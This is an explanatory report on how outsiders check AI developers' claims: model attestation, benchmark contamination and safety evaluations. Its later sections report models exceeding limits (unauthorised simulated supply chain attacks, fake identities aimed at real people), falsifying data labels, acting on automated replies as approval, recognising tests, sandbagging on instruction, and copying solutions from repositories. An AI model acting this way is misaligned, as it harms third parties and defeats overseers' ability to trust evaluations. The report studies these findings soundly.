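1. The developer publishes the hash of the weights it tested.
2. The host loads the weights and the serving software into a protected part of the processor, which calculates their hashes.
3. The processor signs the hashes with a key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.

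Nvidia offers this protection on its recent AI chips. Cai and colleagues measured how much it slowed a small Llama model on one such chip. Speed fell by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and by 15% with a single request. A host with many customers would mostly see the smaller loss, although the experiment doesn't show how the slowdown changes for a large model spread over many chips.

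With attestation, customers no longer have to take the host's word for which model is running, but they must trust the chip's manufacturer. They also need to know what the serving software does, since a program could load the right weights and still send some requests elsewhere. Cai and colleagues therefore want its code to be open. The developer must also publish the hash of the model it tested, and attestation in the host's data centre cannot confirm that the published hash came from that model.

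A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. It is a mathematical proof that a calculation used the weights with a given hash, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights. In principle, a developer could prove that a closed model scored 85% on a benchmark, and later that the same model is answering customers. For now, producing the proofs takes too long. Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system for language models, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. At five minutes per answer, one run of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would take 16.5 hours, and leading models are much larger and write much longer answers. Such a proof also covers only the calculation, so the developer could still have chosen a flattering setup, or run the test many times and proved only the best result.

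Recomputing a sample of the answers takes fewer resources. If a host substitutes another model on 20% of requests and the tester can reliably check 20 random answers, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. But checking answers reliably is difficult. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several APIs with randomness switched off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. Different chips and software round numbers differently, which can change one token and then everything after it.

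Recomputation must tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying a model's output, distinguishes tests of the overall distribution of answers from checks in which both sides share a random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. With the same seed and the same text so far, an honest host and the tester should nearly always pick the same next token. TOPLOC, another system, has the host supply a hash that small rounding differences hardly affect. Shared-seed checks and TOPLOC both need the host's cooperation, and the tester needs the model's weights and the hardware to run them.

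### What a detected difference can mean

Statistical tests are now good at showing that two endpoints differ, but an honest host can differ from the reference for many reasons. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and flagged 14 pairs as different, which they attributed to compression and differences in low-level software. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test always flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral-7B because a space was missing at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

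Hidden instructions, safety filters and legitimate updates can also trigger a test for model substitution. Nebius, one of the hosts with suspected changes, told Chauvin and colleagues that it makes changes regularly. Which model answers can also depend on the user's location, subscription or question. Claude Fable 5, for example, passed questions on some topics to a weaker model. A tester who asks only about other topics, or who has a different kind of account, may see nothing unusual.

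A tester should estimate how large a difference is before accusing anyone. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is useful for this because it measures the distance between two models' outputs. Gao and colleagues found that Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. That discrepancy is serious whatever its cause, unlike a missing space. The tester can then re-run a few benchmarks on the suspect endpoint to see whether the difference affects performance. A compressed copy that scores the same may be acceptable to a customer who cares only about tasks like those in the benchmarks, as long as the host discloses the compression. In 2024, only two of the nine companies that Gao and colleagues tested disclosed changes that could affect the answers.

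Closed models are harder to check because outsiders have no copy of their own. They can use the developer's official API as the reference, as Miao and colleagues did, but this can only catch dishonest resellers, not a developer that serves a different model from the one in its launch report. The best available remedy is to compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. An outsider who runs benchmarks on launch day could also save a few thousand answers to simple questions, for about a dollar. If the model later seems worse, anyone could repeat the questions and see whether its behaviour has changed. This would link the served model to the independent scores, but not to the developer's own scores if those came from an unreleased version.

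### Checks run by the developer

Developers of open-weight models are better able to check other hosts because they know how the model should behave. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, publishes a tool called K2 Vendor Verifier. It sends the same requests to Moonshot's own API and to other hosts, then compares when the model uses a tool and whether its instructions to the tool are correctly formatted. These checks suit a model that people use mainly with tools, since a badly formatted instruction can make a whole task fail.

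Such a comparison is better at finding faulty serving than at proving which model is being served. A compressed copy that formats its instructions correctly could pass, and a host could recognise the published requests. Moonshot itself also sells access to Kimi K2, so it is grading its competitors. Outsiders can repeat the comparison, but it uses Moonshot's own API as the reference. To check that API too, they would need to run the published weights themselves.

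## Had the model already seen the test questions?

An outsider can confirm which model is answering, copy every setting and still reproduce a score inflated by contamination. Public benchmarks are the most exposed because developers train on text from the internet, where people post the questions, solutions and discussions of both.

Suppose a model can solve 70% of questions of a certain kind, and has also memorised the answers to 20% of the questions on one test. It gets all of the memorised questions right and 70% of the rest. If *a* is the share it can solve by itself and *c* is the share it has memorised, then

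$$\text{score}=c+(1-c)\,a=a+c\,(1-a)$$

The score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%. The model gains six points on this test but none on any other, and re-running the test gives 76% again.

Memorised answers add most to the score where the model is weak, because the last term, *c*(1 − *a*), shrinks as *a* rises. A model that can already solve 95% of the questions gains only one point from memorising the same 20%. Contamination can therefore distort scores on hard tests much more than on easy ones.

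Developers often try to prevent contamination by removing documents that share long runs of words with a benchmark, but this can miss rephrased questions. Other developers add benchmark questions to the training data themselves. Osváth, Molnár and colleagues (2026) point out in *Made in Hungary* that the team behind ChatPULI, a Hungarian chat model, included 7,344 prompts from the Hungarian benchmark HuLU in its training data. The team disclosed this and credited part of the model's improvement to it. Outsiders can't count on such disclosures, and few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually look for signs of contamination in the scores.

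### Comparing old questions with new ones

To check a public test, an outsider can write new questions of the same difficulty, keep them private and run the model on both sets with the same settings. The score may drop simply because the new questions are harder, so the tester also needs a reference model that cannot have seen the public test, usually because its training data is older. If *P* is a score on the public set and *H* a score on the held-out set, the estimate is

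$$\text{excess}=(P_{\text{model}}-H_{\text{model}})-(P_{\text{ref}}-H_{\text{ref}})$$

For example, a model might score 90% on the public questions and 84% on the private ones, a gap of six points. If the reference model scores 80% and 79%, the private questions seem to be about one point harder. That leaves an excess of five points that difficulty doesn't explain.

The estimate combines four scores, and each adds noise. With 200 questions in each set, the textbook formula gives a standard error of about 5.2 points for the excess, so a five-point excess could easily be chance. With 1,205 questions in each set, the standard error falls to 2.1 points, and the same excess is fairly strong evidence. The true error may be somewhat smaller, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Many private test sets are much too small to detect a five-point excess reliably.

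### GSM1k, the 2024 remake of a maths test

The best-documented use of this method tested models that are now obsolete. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made a new version of GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems. Their team at the data company Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

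Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a certain number of steps to solve, and wrote new ones that took the same number. A second person then solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a further quality audit. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be similar in size to GSM8K's, because models have more trouble with large numbers.

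The researchers checked the match in three ways:

- People who had to find the one GSM1k problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. The difference is well within chance, but it gives no sign that the new problems are harder.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained only on data from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets.

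The reference gap from the third check was close to zero, so the researchers could treat a model's drop in score as a direct estimate of inflation. However, both reference models are very weak, and a model that solves few problems in either set provides little evidence about whether the sets differ slightly in difficulty.

The models with the largest drops scored about eight points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on the old ones in GSM8K. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did better on the old problems. They hadn't merely memorised answers, though. Phi-2 scored six points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

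Many of the leading models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems without having seen them. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. The formula for memorised answers also supports this explanation, because top models were already scoring over 95% on GSM8K and memorisation could add little to their scores. The result is therefore weak evidence about these developers' scores on harder tests.

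To look for direct signs of memorisation, the researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K questions, using the average log probability per character. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as *r*², which would mean a correlation of 0.6, but its results section gives it as the correlation itself.) A correlation of 0.36 is modest, so word-for-word recall explains only part of the drops.

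Some models didn't fit the pattern. The base version of Mixtral-8x22b gave the questions the lowest probability of any model and its chat version gave them the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts. Llemma's score barely dropped, even though its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data. The researchers suggest that developers can also overfit to a benchmark by training on very similar problems or by choosing the checkpoint that scores best on it. Any of these causes can produce a gap between scores on old and new questions, so a buyer can use the gap to judge whether the public score is too high, but it doesn't prove that the developer trained on the test.

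### Later comparisons

Results in newer studies vary by test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of how to test coding models, describes a 2025 comparison by Prathifkumar and colleagues. Models did about three times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on other tasks from popular Python projects, and about six times as well at finding the right file to edit. This gap is far larger than the one on GSM1k. But the researchers did not establish that the tasks were equally hard, so Jarmak treats the result as indicating only the direction of the difference, not its size.

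Matching is easier for short questions. Jarmak also reports that Haimes and colleagues (2024) built a matching version of a public question-answering benchmark and required it to pass four statistical checks of similarity. Some of the 20 models they tested still scored as much as 16 points higher on the public version.

Without a private twin, an outsider can compare a model's scores across public benchmarks. A model that does much better on one maths test than its results on similar tests would predict may have trained on that test. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in maths scores in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated leading models' results on AIME 2025, a school maths competition. Such comparisons need no new testing because they reuse existing scores, but they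 can miss contamination that affects all the benchmarks equally, and they can mistake a real strength in one kind of problem for contamination.

Some benchmarks have a public part and a private part, which makes it easy to compare scores, but the comparison may not be fair if the parts differ in difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 than on the semi-private ones, but without a reference model nobody can tell whether the public games were familiar or easier. A private part also helps only if testers use it. HuLU has a held-out test set, but Osváth and colleagues note that the developers of another Hungarian model, Racka, reported scores on the public validation questions instead.

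### SWE-bench: memorised fixes and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified has two problems that can push scores in opposite directions. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the faulty tasks had tests that reject correct repairs, for instance because the tests call a function by a name that the task description never mentions. Others had tests that check for features the description does not ask for.

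Faulty tests like these make a model that hasn't seen the questions look worse than it is. If all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer without that knowledge would score at most 83.6%. When OpenAI published its audit, the best models had reached 80.9%.

Contamination can turn these faults into an advantage for some models, because a model trained on the original repair may produce the name that the tests require. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the Django project had added this parameter around version 4.1. That information was in the project's release notes but not in the task.

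To look for contamination in other models, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details from the task description. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced the changed code and its line numbers. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have leaked hints, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The audit is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorised or how many points this added to its score, so readers cannot use the audit to correct the scores.

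OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same method had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tasks, as its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) explains.

| | SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | SWE-bench Pro, July 2026 |
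|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Tasks reviewed in detail | 138 | 286 |
| Faulty tasks | about 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Signs of contamination | exact repairs for some tasks, in all three models | fewer and milder (February check) |

AI agents produced the lower count for SWE-bench Pro, and a researcher reviewed their findings. Human engineers produced the higher count. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an outsider's audit of the whole set. The audit classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. The outsider reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

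Some of the faults can raise scores. In 4.1% to 9.4% of the tasks, the main problem was that the tests check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. By the agents' count, another 23.3% of the tasks have other faults, mostly ones that can make a correct repair fail. Yet the best model passed 80.3% of all tasks, so it must have passed at least some of that 23.3%. It may have used the surrounding code to guess what the tests required, or it may have seen the original repair, and the score doesn't show which.

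The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. As with IQuest-Coder, this copying happened during the test, so it differs from contamination, in which a model learns the solutions in training. Deleting the version histories doesn't remove solutions a model has already learned.

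### EVMbench and the security of smart contracts

The same two problems arose with EVMbench, which OpenAI released in February 2026 with the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec. It tests whether a model can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. Its 120 flaws come from 40 published code audits. The best models found 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. If the models scored higher because they had memorised the audit reports, these figures would overstate how much they could help defenders or thieves.

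OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, objected that most of the audits used in EVMbench date from 2024 and 2025, while the training data of leading models ends between May and August 2025. EVMbench cuts off internet access during the test, but a model can still use a report it was trained on. The benchmark's files also include a canary string, a unique marker that helps developers find them and remove them from future training data. It doesn't help developers filter out reports that were already published without it.

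OpenZeppelin then examined the EVMbench audits from after August 2025, which the models were least likely to have seen. It judged four of the flaws labelled high severity to be invalid because the described attacks do not work. Two of the four relied on a kind of arithmetic error that the programming language now blocks automatically. A model that correctly ignored these flaws would lose points.

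In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) instead used 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, later than the release of every model they tested. Five setups each attempted all 22 exploits, and all 110 attempts failed. The best of eight setups found the flaw in 65% of cases.

Chance can't explain a fall from 72.2% to zero. Even if the five setups always succeed or fail together, leaving only 22 independent attempts, zero successes would be very unlikely with a true rate above about 13%. Contamination may not be the main cause either, because the new exploit task was stricter. The models got no hints, had to gather the state of the blockchain themselves and had to make a profit. The results for finding flaws are also evidence against memorisation, because the best setup in the same study found only 47.5% of EVMbench's flaws, a lower share than the 65% found in the 22 fresh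 cases. But that comparison is uncertain too, because the 65% score has a standard error of ten points, and a flaw that a thief has already exploited may be easier to notice than one from an audit report.

Both critiques come from people with a commercial interest in the answer. OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI security tools, and two of the three researchers have ties to the security company BlockSec. Still, outsiders can check their main points, because EVMbench is public and the researchers have released their data.

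### Who may hold the questions?

Keeping test questions from the public isn't enough if the developer has them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the benchmark on which it reported an early score for o3. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until the day OpenAI presented that score. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier.

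Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. He said the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them, and that Epoch kept a held-out set that OpenAI had never seen. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath, and the company had not yet replied to Meyer's question. But outsiders cannot check whether a developer has kept a verbal promise. Even without training on the problems, a developer could use them to choose between checkpoints or adjust a harness, and either would raise the score.

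The held-out set is a better safeguard than the promise. If a model does equally well on the problems OpenAI has seen and on comparable ones it hasn't, access probably made little difference. This can reassure others only if Epoch publishes the two scores separately, along with the number of problems in each set.

Even a developer with no special access to a test can get its questions, because anyone testing a closed model has to send every question to the developer's servers as plain text, and the developer can store them. If the answers are kept private, the developer could have experts or a stronger model work them out. Zhang, Da and colleagues had to send GSM1k to several companies this way. They believed that developers typically don't train on such data, but couldn't confirm it.

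The ARC Prize Foundation declined to test Claude Fable 5 because of this risk. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize offered to publish results if it could test without handing over its private questions. Anthropic may have had safety reasons for the rule, and storing prompts for 30 days doesn't mean training on them. But ARC Prize uses the same questions to compare many companies' models, and it can't take them back once someone has copied them. Its refusal protected the questions but left the public without a verified score.

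There are several ways to limit the damage from exposure:

- **Keep some questions in reserve.** Zhang, Da and colleagues held back a small number of finished problems that they never sent to anyone. If a later model does better on the exposed problems than on the reserve, the exposed ones may have leaked. At most 170 problems were available for this, and a score of 90% on 170 problems has a standard error of 2.3 points, so a small leak would go unnoticed.
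- **Use each question once.** A program can generate a new version of a problem with different numbers for every test. This works for arithmetic, but it produces many variations of a few problems instead of a wide range of them.
- **Use questions newer than the model.** Peng, Wu and Zhou did this with their 22 attacks. The questions need no secrecy, because they did not exist when the developer collected its training data. Jarmak points out the drawback, which is that every period brings different tasks, so scores from different periods are hard to compare.
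- **Run the model where the developer can't see the questions.** A tester can do this with an open-weight model on its own computers. For a closed model, secure hardware might offer something similar.

Newer questions are probably best for checking a single launch, while a private set with some questions held in reserve is better for tracking progress over several years. The owner of a private set should also publish who has had access to it and how often it has gone through each company's API, because each use weakens its protection.

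### When errors in a private test look like contamination

Keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Suppose 6% of the answers in a private set are wrong, the public set has no errors, and the questions are otherwise equally hard. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly will score 90% on the public set but only about 84.6% on the private one, and that 5.4-point drop will look the same as if the model had already seen the public questions.

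A good reference model would reveal the problem. One whose true score is 80% would drop to 75.2%, a loss of 4.8 points, so the calculated excess would be only 0.6 points. But a model old enough to be certainly uncontaminated may solve almost nothing on a difficult modern test. If it scores 2%, the errors in the private questions would lower its score by only about 0.1 points, and the calculated excess would be 5.3 points even without contamination. The same thing happens if the private questions are harder rather than wrong, because a model that already fails nearly every question can't score much lower.

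The subtraction therefore works well only if the reference model is roughly as capable as the model being tested, and the newest models have no such reference. Human experts can serve as the reference instead, since they can attempt both sets without having seen either, but hiring them gets expensive when a problem takes hours or days. For harder benchmarks, the conclusion therefore depends more on trusting the owner's claim that the two sets match.

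Outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro and EVMbench because they could read the tasks. They mostly could not read FrontierMath's problems, and Epoch itself eventually corrected the faulty ones. Independent experts could review a private test set under a confidentiality agreement before anyone draws conclusions from it. The owner can also promise to publish the questions later. Zhang, Da and colleagues committed to releasing GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. After release, anyone could look for errors in the old results, but the set could no longer serve as a private test for new models.

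## Do published safety results hold up when outsiders test the model?

Outside testers have largely confirmed developers' published claims about their models' dangerous abilities, but have found more to dispute in claims about behaviour. OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra keeps to its authorised limits better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own test, however, Astra carried out unauthorised simulated attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

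Disagreements about safety results are harder to settle than disputes about benchmark scores. Anyone with the tasks and the setup can repeat a coding test, but testers often keep dangerous tasks secret. OpenAI, for instance, is withholding the names of the products that Astra broke into during its tests, because some may still be vulnerable. Testers may also miss a capability if they don't try hard enough to draw it out, and a model that behaves safely in tests may behave differently when nobody is testing it.

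### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose a tester tries 300 times to make a model do something harmful and fails every time. As with repeated tries at a benchmark task, *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the success rate per attempt. The usual upper limit for *p* is the value at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

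If none of n attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 attempts with no successes, the limit is 3/300, so the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a user who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 1,000 is almost certain to.

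The rule also holds only if users try the same kinds of things as the tester. Someone who learns from each failure and changes approach may succeed much more than 1% of the time.

The largest clean result for Astra comes from a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had previously given to the company's models. A monitoring model rated Astra's behaviour on each task from 0 to 4, where 4 means the model was pursuing a broader harmful plan. It gave no 4s, which puts the upper limit on the rate of such behaviour at about one in 18,000 tasks. That is low, but it would still allow about 55 cases in a million tasks. The limit applies only to similar tasks and to behaviour the monitor can recognise.

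### Does Astra stay within its limits?

OpenAI tested this with a honeypot, a tempting target that the model is supposed to leave alone. It took some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of software attacks, and hid a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that was not part of the assignment. With production safeguards off and reasoning effort at its maximum, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

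AISI tempted the model differently, with a difficult simulated hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool and website, so the model could not reach a real system. AISI then looked for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. OpenAI's system card includes an early result in which Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs.

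AISI published its own report on 28 September 2026, 25 days after the card. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the new rates, which AISI measured with the model's cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) switched off. The table compares them with OpenAI's tests:

| Test | Astra (%) | Sol (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
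| OpenAI: attacked the honeypot | 0 | 55.4 | – |
| OpenAI: tried to get around a blocked command | 0 | 5 | – |
| OpenAI: looked for a way past a warning | 19 | 64 | – |
| AISI, in OpenAI's card: supply chain attack | 12.0 | – | – |
| AISI, own report: completed supply chain attack | 29.2 | 6.3 | 0 |

Astra did better than Sol in all three of OpenAI's tests and worse in AISI's. Both organisations can be right, because a model may learn to behave well in one situation but not in another. OpenAI built its honeypot after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on similar honeypots, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. AISI based its scenario on other incidents, in which models had attacked real open-source projects.

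The card gave no rate for Sol, Astra's predecessor, in AISI's test, so readers on launch day could not see that Astra did worse. OpenAI does warn in the card that zero attacks on the honeypot don't show that Astra would respect every boundary. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the warnings about its alignment tests.

It is unclear why AISI's rate for Astra rose from 12.0% to 29.2%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise, since the standard error of the first figure is only 1.5 points. A stricter definition would not explain it either, since the higher figure counts only completed attacks. AISI may have changed the scenarios or tested a different checkpoint.

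The later percentages match 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for Sol, though larger totals would also fit. With 48 runs per model, Astra's attack rate would still be too far above Sol's to explain by chance. But zero attacks in 48 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to 6% for GPT-5.5, about the same as Sol's, so this result would be weak evidence that GPT-5.5 behaves better than Sol.

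Astra attacked much less often, in only 2 of 500 runs, when AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits. A company can therefore prevent most of this behaviour by spelling out the limits of a task, but a small test could easily miss the remaining attacks. If the true rate is 0.4%, there is a 67% chance that a test of 100 runs would include no attacks.

Astra also often asked for permission before acting, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. More reassuringly, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being told to.

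### When the model notices the test

AISI considers simulation awareness the main weakness of its result. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can get hurt, 29.2% overstates the real danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their permitted limits. A model that behaves well only when it believes its surroundings are real could cause harm by making the same mistake.

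A model that recognises a test can also look safer than it is. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 50.6% of samples across Apollo's tests at maximum effort, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested.

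Suppose a model recognises a test in a share *r* of runs, always behaves well in those, and otherwise behaves as it would in normal use. If the tester measures a misconduct rate *m*, the rate in normal use is

$$\text{rate in normal use}=\frac{m}{1-r}$$

With *m* = 0.17% and *r* = 50%, the rate in normal use is 0.34%, which is still very low. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. If the model actually recognised 99% of the tests, the rate in normal use would be 17%. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, decided that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

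OpenAI tried to remove this effect from its simulation of coding tasks. Across all the tasks, Astra had 34 serious flags (severity 3 or higher), 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra had about 57% fewer, so visible awareness doesn't explain its advantage.

Test results might still be affected if the model knows it is being tested but doesn't show this in its reasoning. Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling what it writes while it reasons. When OpenAI gave it rules to follow in its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, it complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol at a similar length. OpenAI also found that Astra can deliberately do badly on a test when told to, without specialised monitors noticing. That doesn't mean it does so unprompted, but a low score on a dangerous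 task is weaker evidence that the model can't do the task if it could have scored low on purpose.

Disguising tests better may help only a little. In April 2026, AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent it had placed in an isolated environment, identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's precautions.

### A test that reached real people

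A tester can avoid the problem of simulation by connecting the model to the real internet, but the model can then take actions that reach people outside the test. In the summer of 2026, AISI ran seven models on two simulated company networks, 122 times in total, to compare the networks. It left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and found that some agents had taken unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Most of the incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, while Sol carried out two unauthorised actions.

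Anthropic confirmed that its agent had created fake identities, and thanked AISI for its leadership on the incident (Carrier Management, 2026). Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that studies AI risks, said the model apparently knew it was deceiving a real person. He took this as a sign that Anthropic understands its models less well than it thinks.

The setup was partly to blame. AISI hadn't restricted the agents' network access, which surprised Willison. Because AISI had also switched off the classifiers, he wasn't at all surprised by the attacks. OpenAI points out that nobody had given the agents explicit rules for using the internet, and AISI agrees that this may have contributed. The runs therefore can't show how often these models attack strangers in normal use. But the incident counts against the idea that models only misbehave in simulations, and it led AISI to investigate its own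 testing as well as the models.

### Outsiders can find less than the developer

An outside test can also miss an ability that the developer found. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 tasks that involve attacking real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven tasks in the hardest category, Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's own report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, confirms the Elite result.

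OpenAI's security experts, however, saw Astra break into hardened targets. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, then another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. It also compromised the core of an operating system within 12 hours. The experts supervised for safety but gave no advice. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety rules.

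Differences in effort could explain this. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular worked without public internet access. The targets also differed. Seven tasks are also too few to show that Astra lacks the ability. With no successes in seven tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 35% (exact 95% confidence limit). From Irregular's results alone, a reader might have concluded that hardened systems were safe from Astra.

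The number of attempts matters too. One of AISI's older tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step break-in to a company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. If the model's true success rate is 20%, a tester who made only three attempts would have had a 51% chance of seeing it fail every time. AISI has also found that models do better when testers let them use more computation, so a low limit on computation can make a model look safer than it is.

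A newer test from AISI, Zero Energy, supports OpenAI's view of Astra. AISI spent five months building this simulated company network and deliberately left no planned way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. Sol failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate is probably at least 78%.

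However, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that both Astra models were mistakenly given more initial access to the internal network than AISI had intended. The results therefore show what the models can do once inside a network, but provide little evidence about whether they could have got in. AISI still regards the results as a minimum because it thinks the models can probably do more than it saw.

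In 2025, CAISI, a US government body, nearly underestimated a danger while testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. It found two previously unknown security flaws but at first thought attackers could not use them. After more work, it built a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025).

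### Refusals that look like inability

A model may also score badly on a dangerous test because it refuses to answer. A harmful user who gets past the refusals would then find a more capable model than the score suggests. OpenAI therefore reports two scores for Astra on biology tests, one that counts refusals as wrong answers and one that counts them as right answers. A third score, which leaves the refused questions out, follows from these two:

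| Test | Refusals wrong (%) | Refusals left out (%) | Refusals right (%) | OpenAI's threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 31 |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3 | 86.4 | 90.0 | 80 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4 | 57.0 | 63.5 | 36.4 |
| ProtocolQA | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.4 | 54 |

How refusals are counted determines whether Astra exceeds the threshold on the tacit knowledge test, which asks about things people normally learn only by working in a laboratory. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, got 6 wrong and refused 16. Counting refusals as wrong puts it well below the threshold, while either of the other methods puts it above. OpenAI uses the highest score, which is the cautious choice for a test of dangerous capabilities but would be a poor one for a sales comparison.

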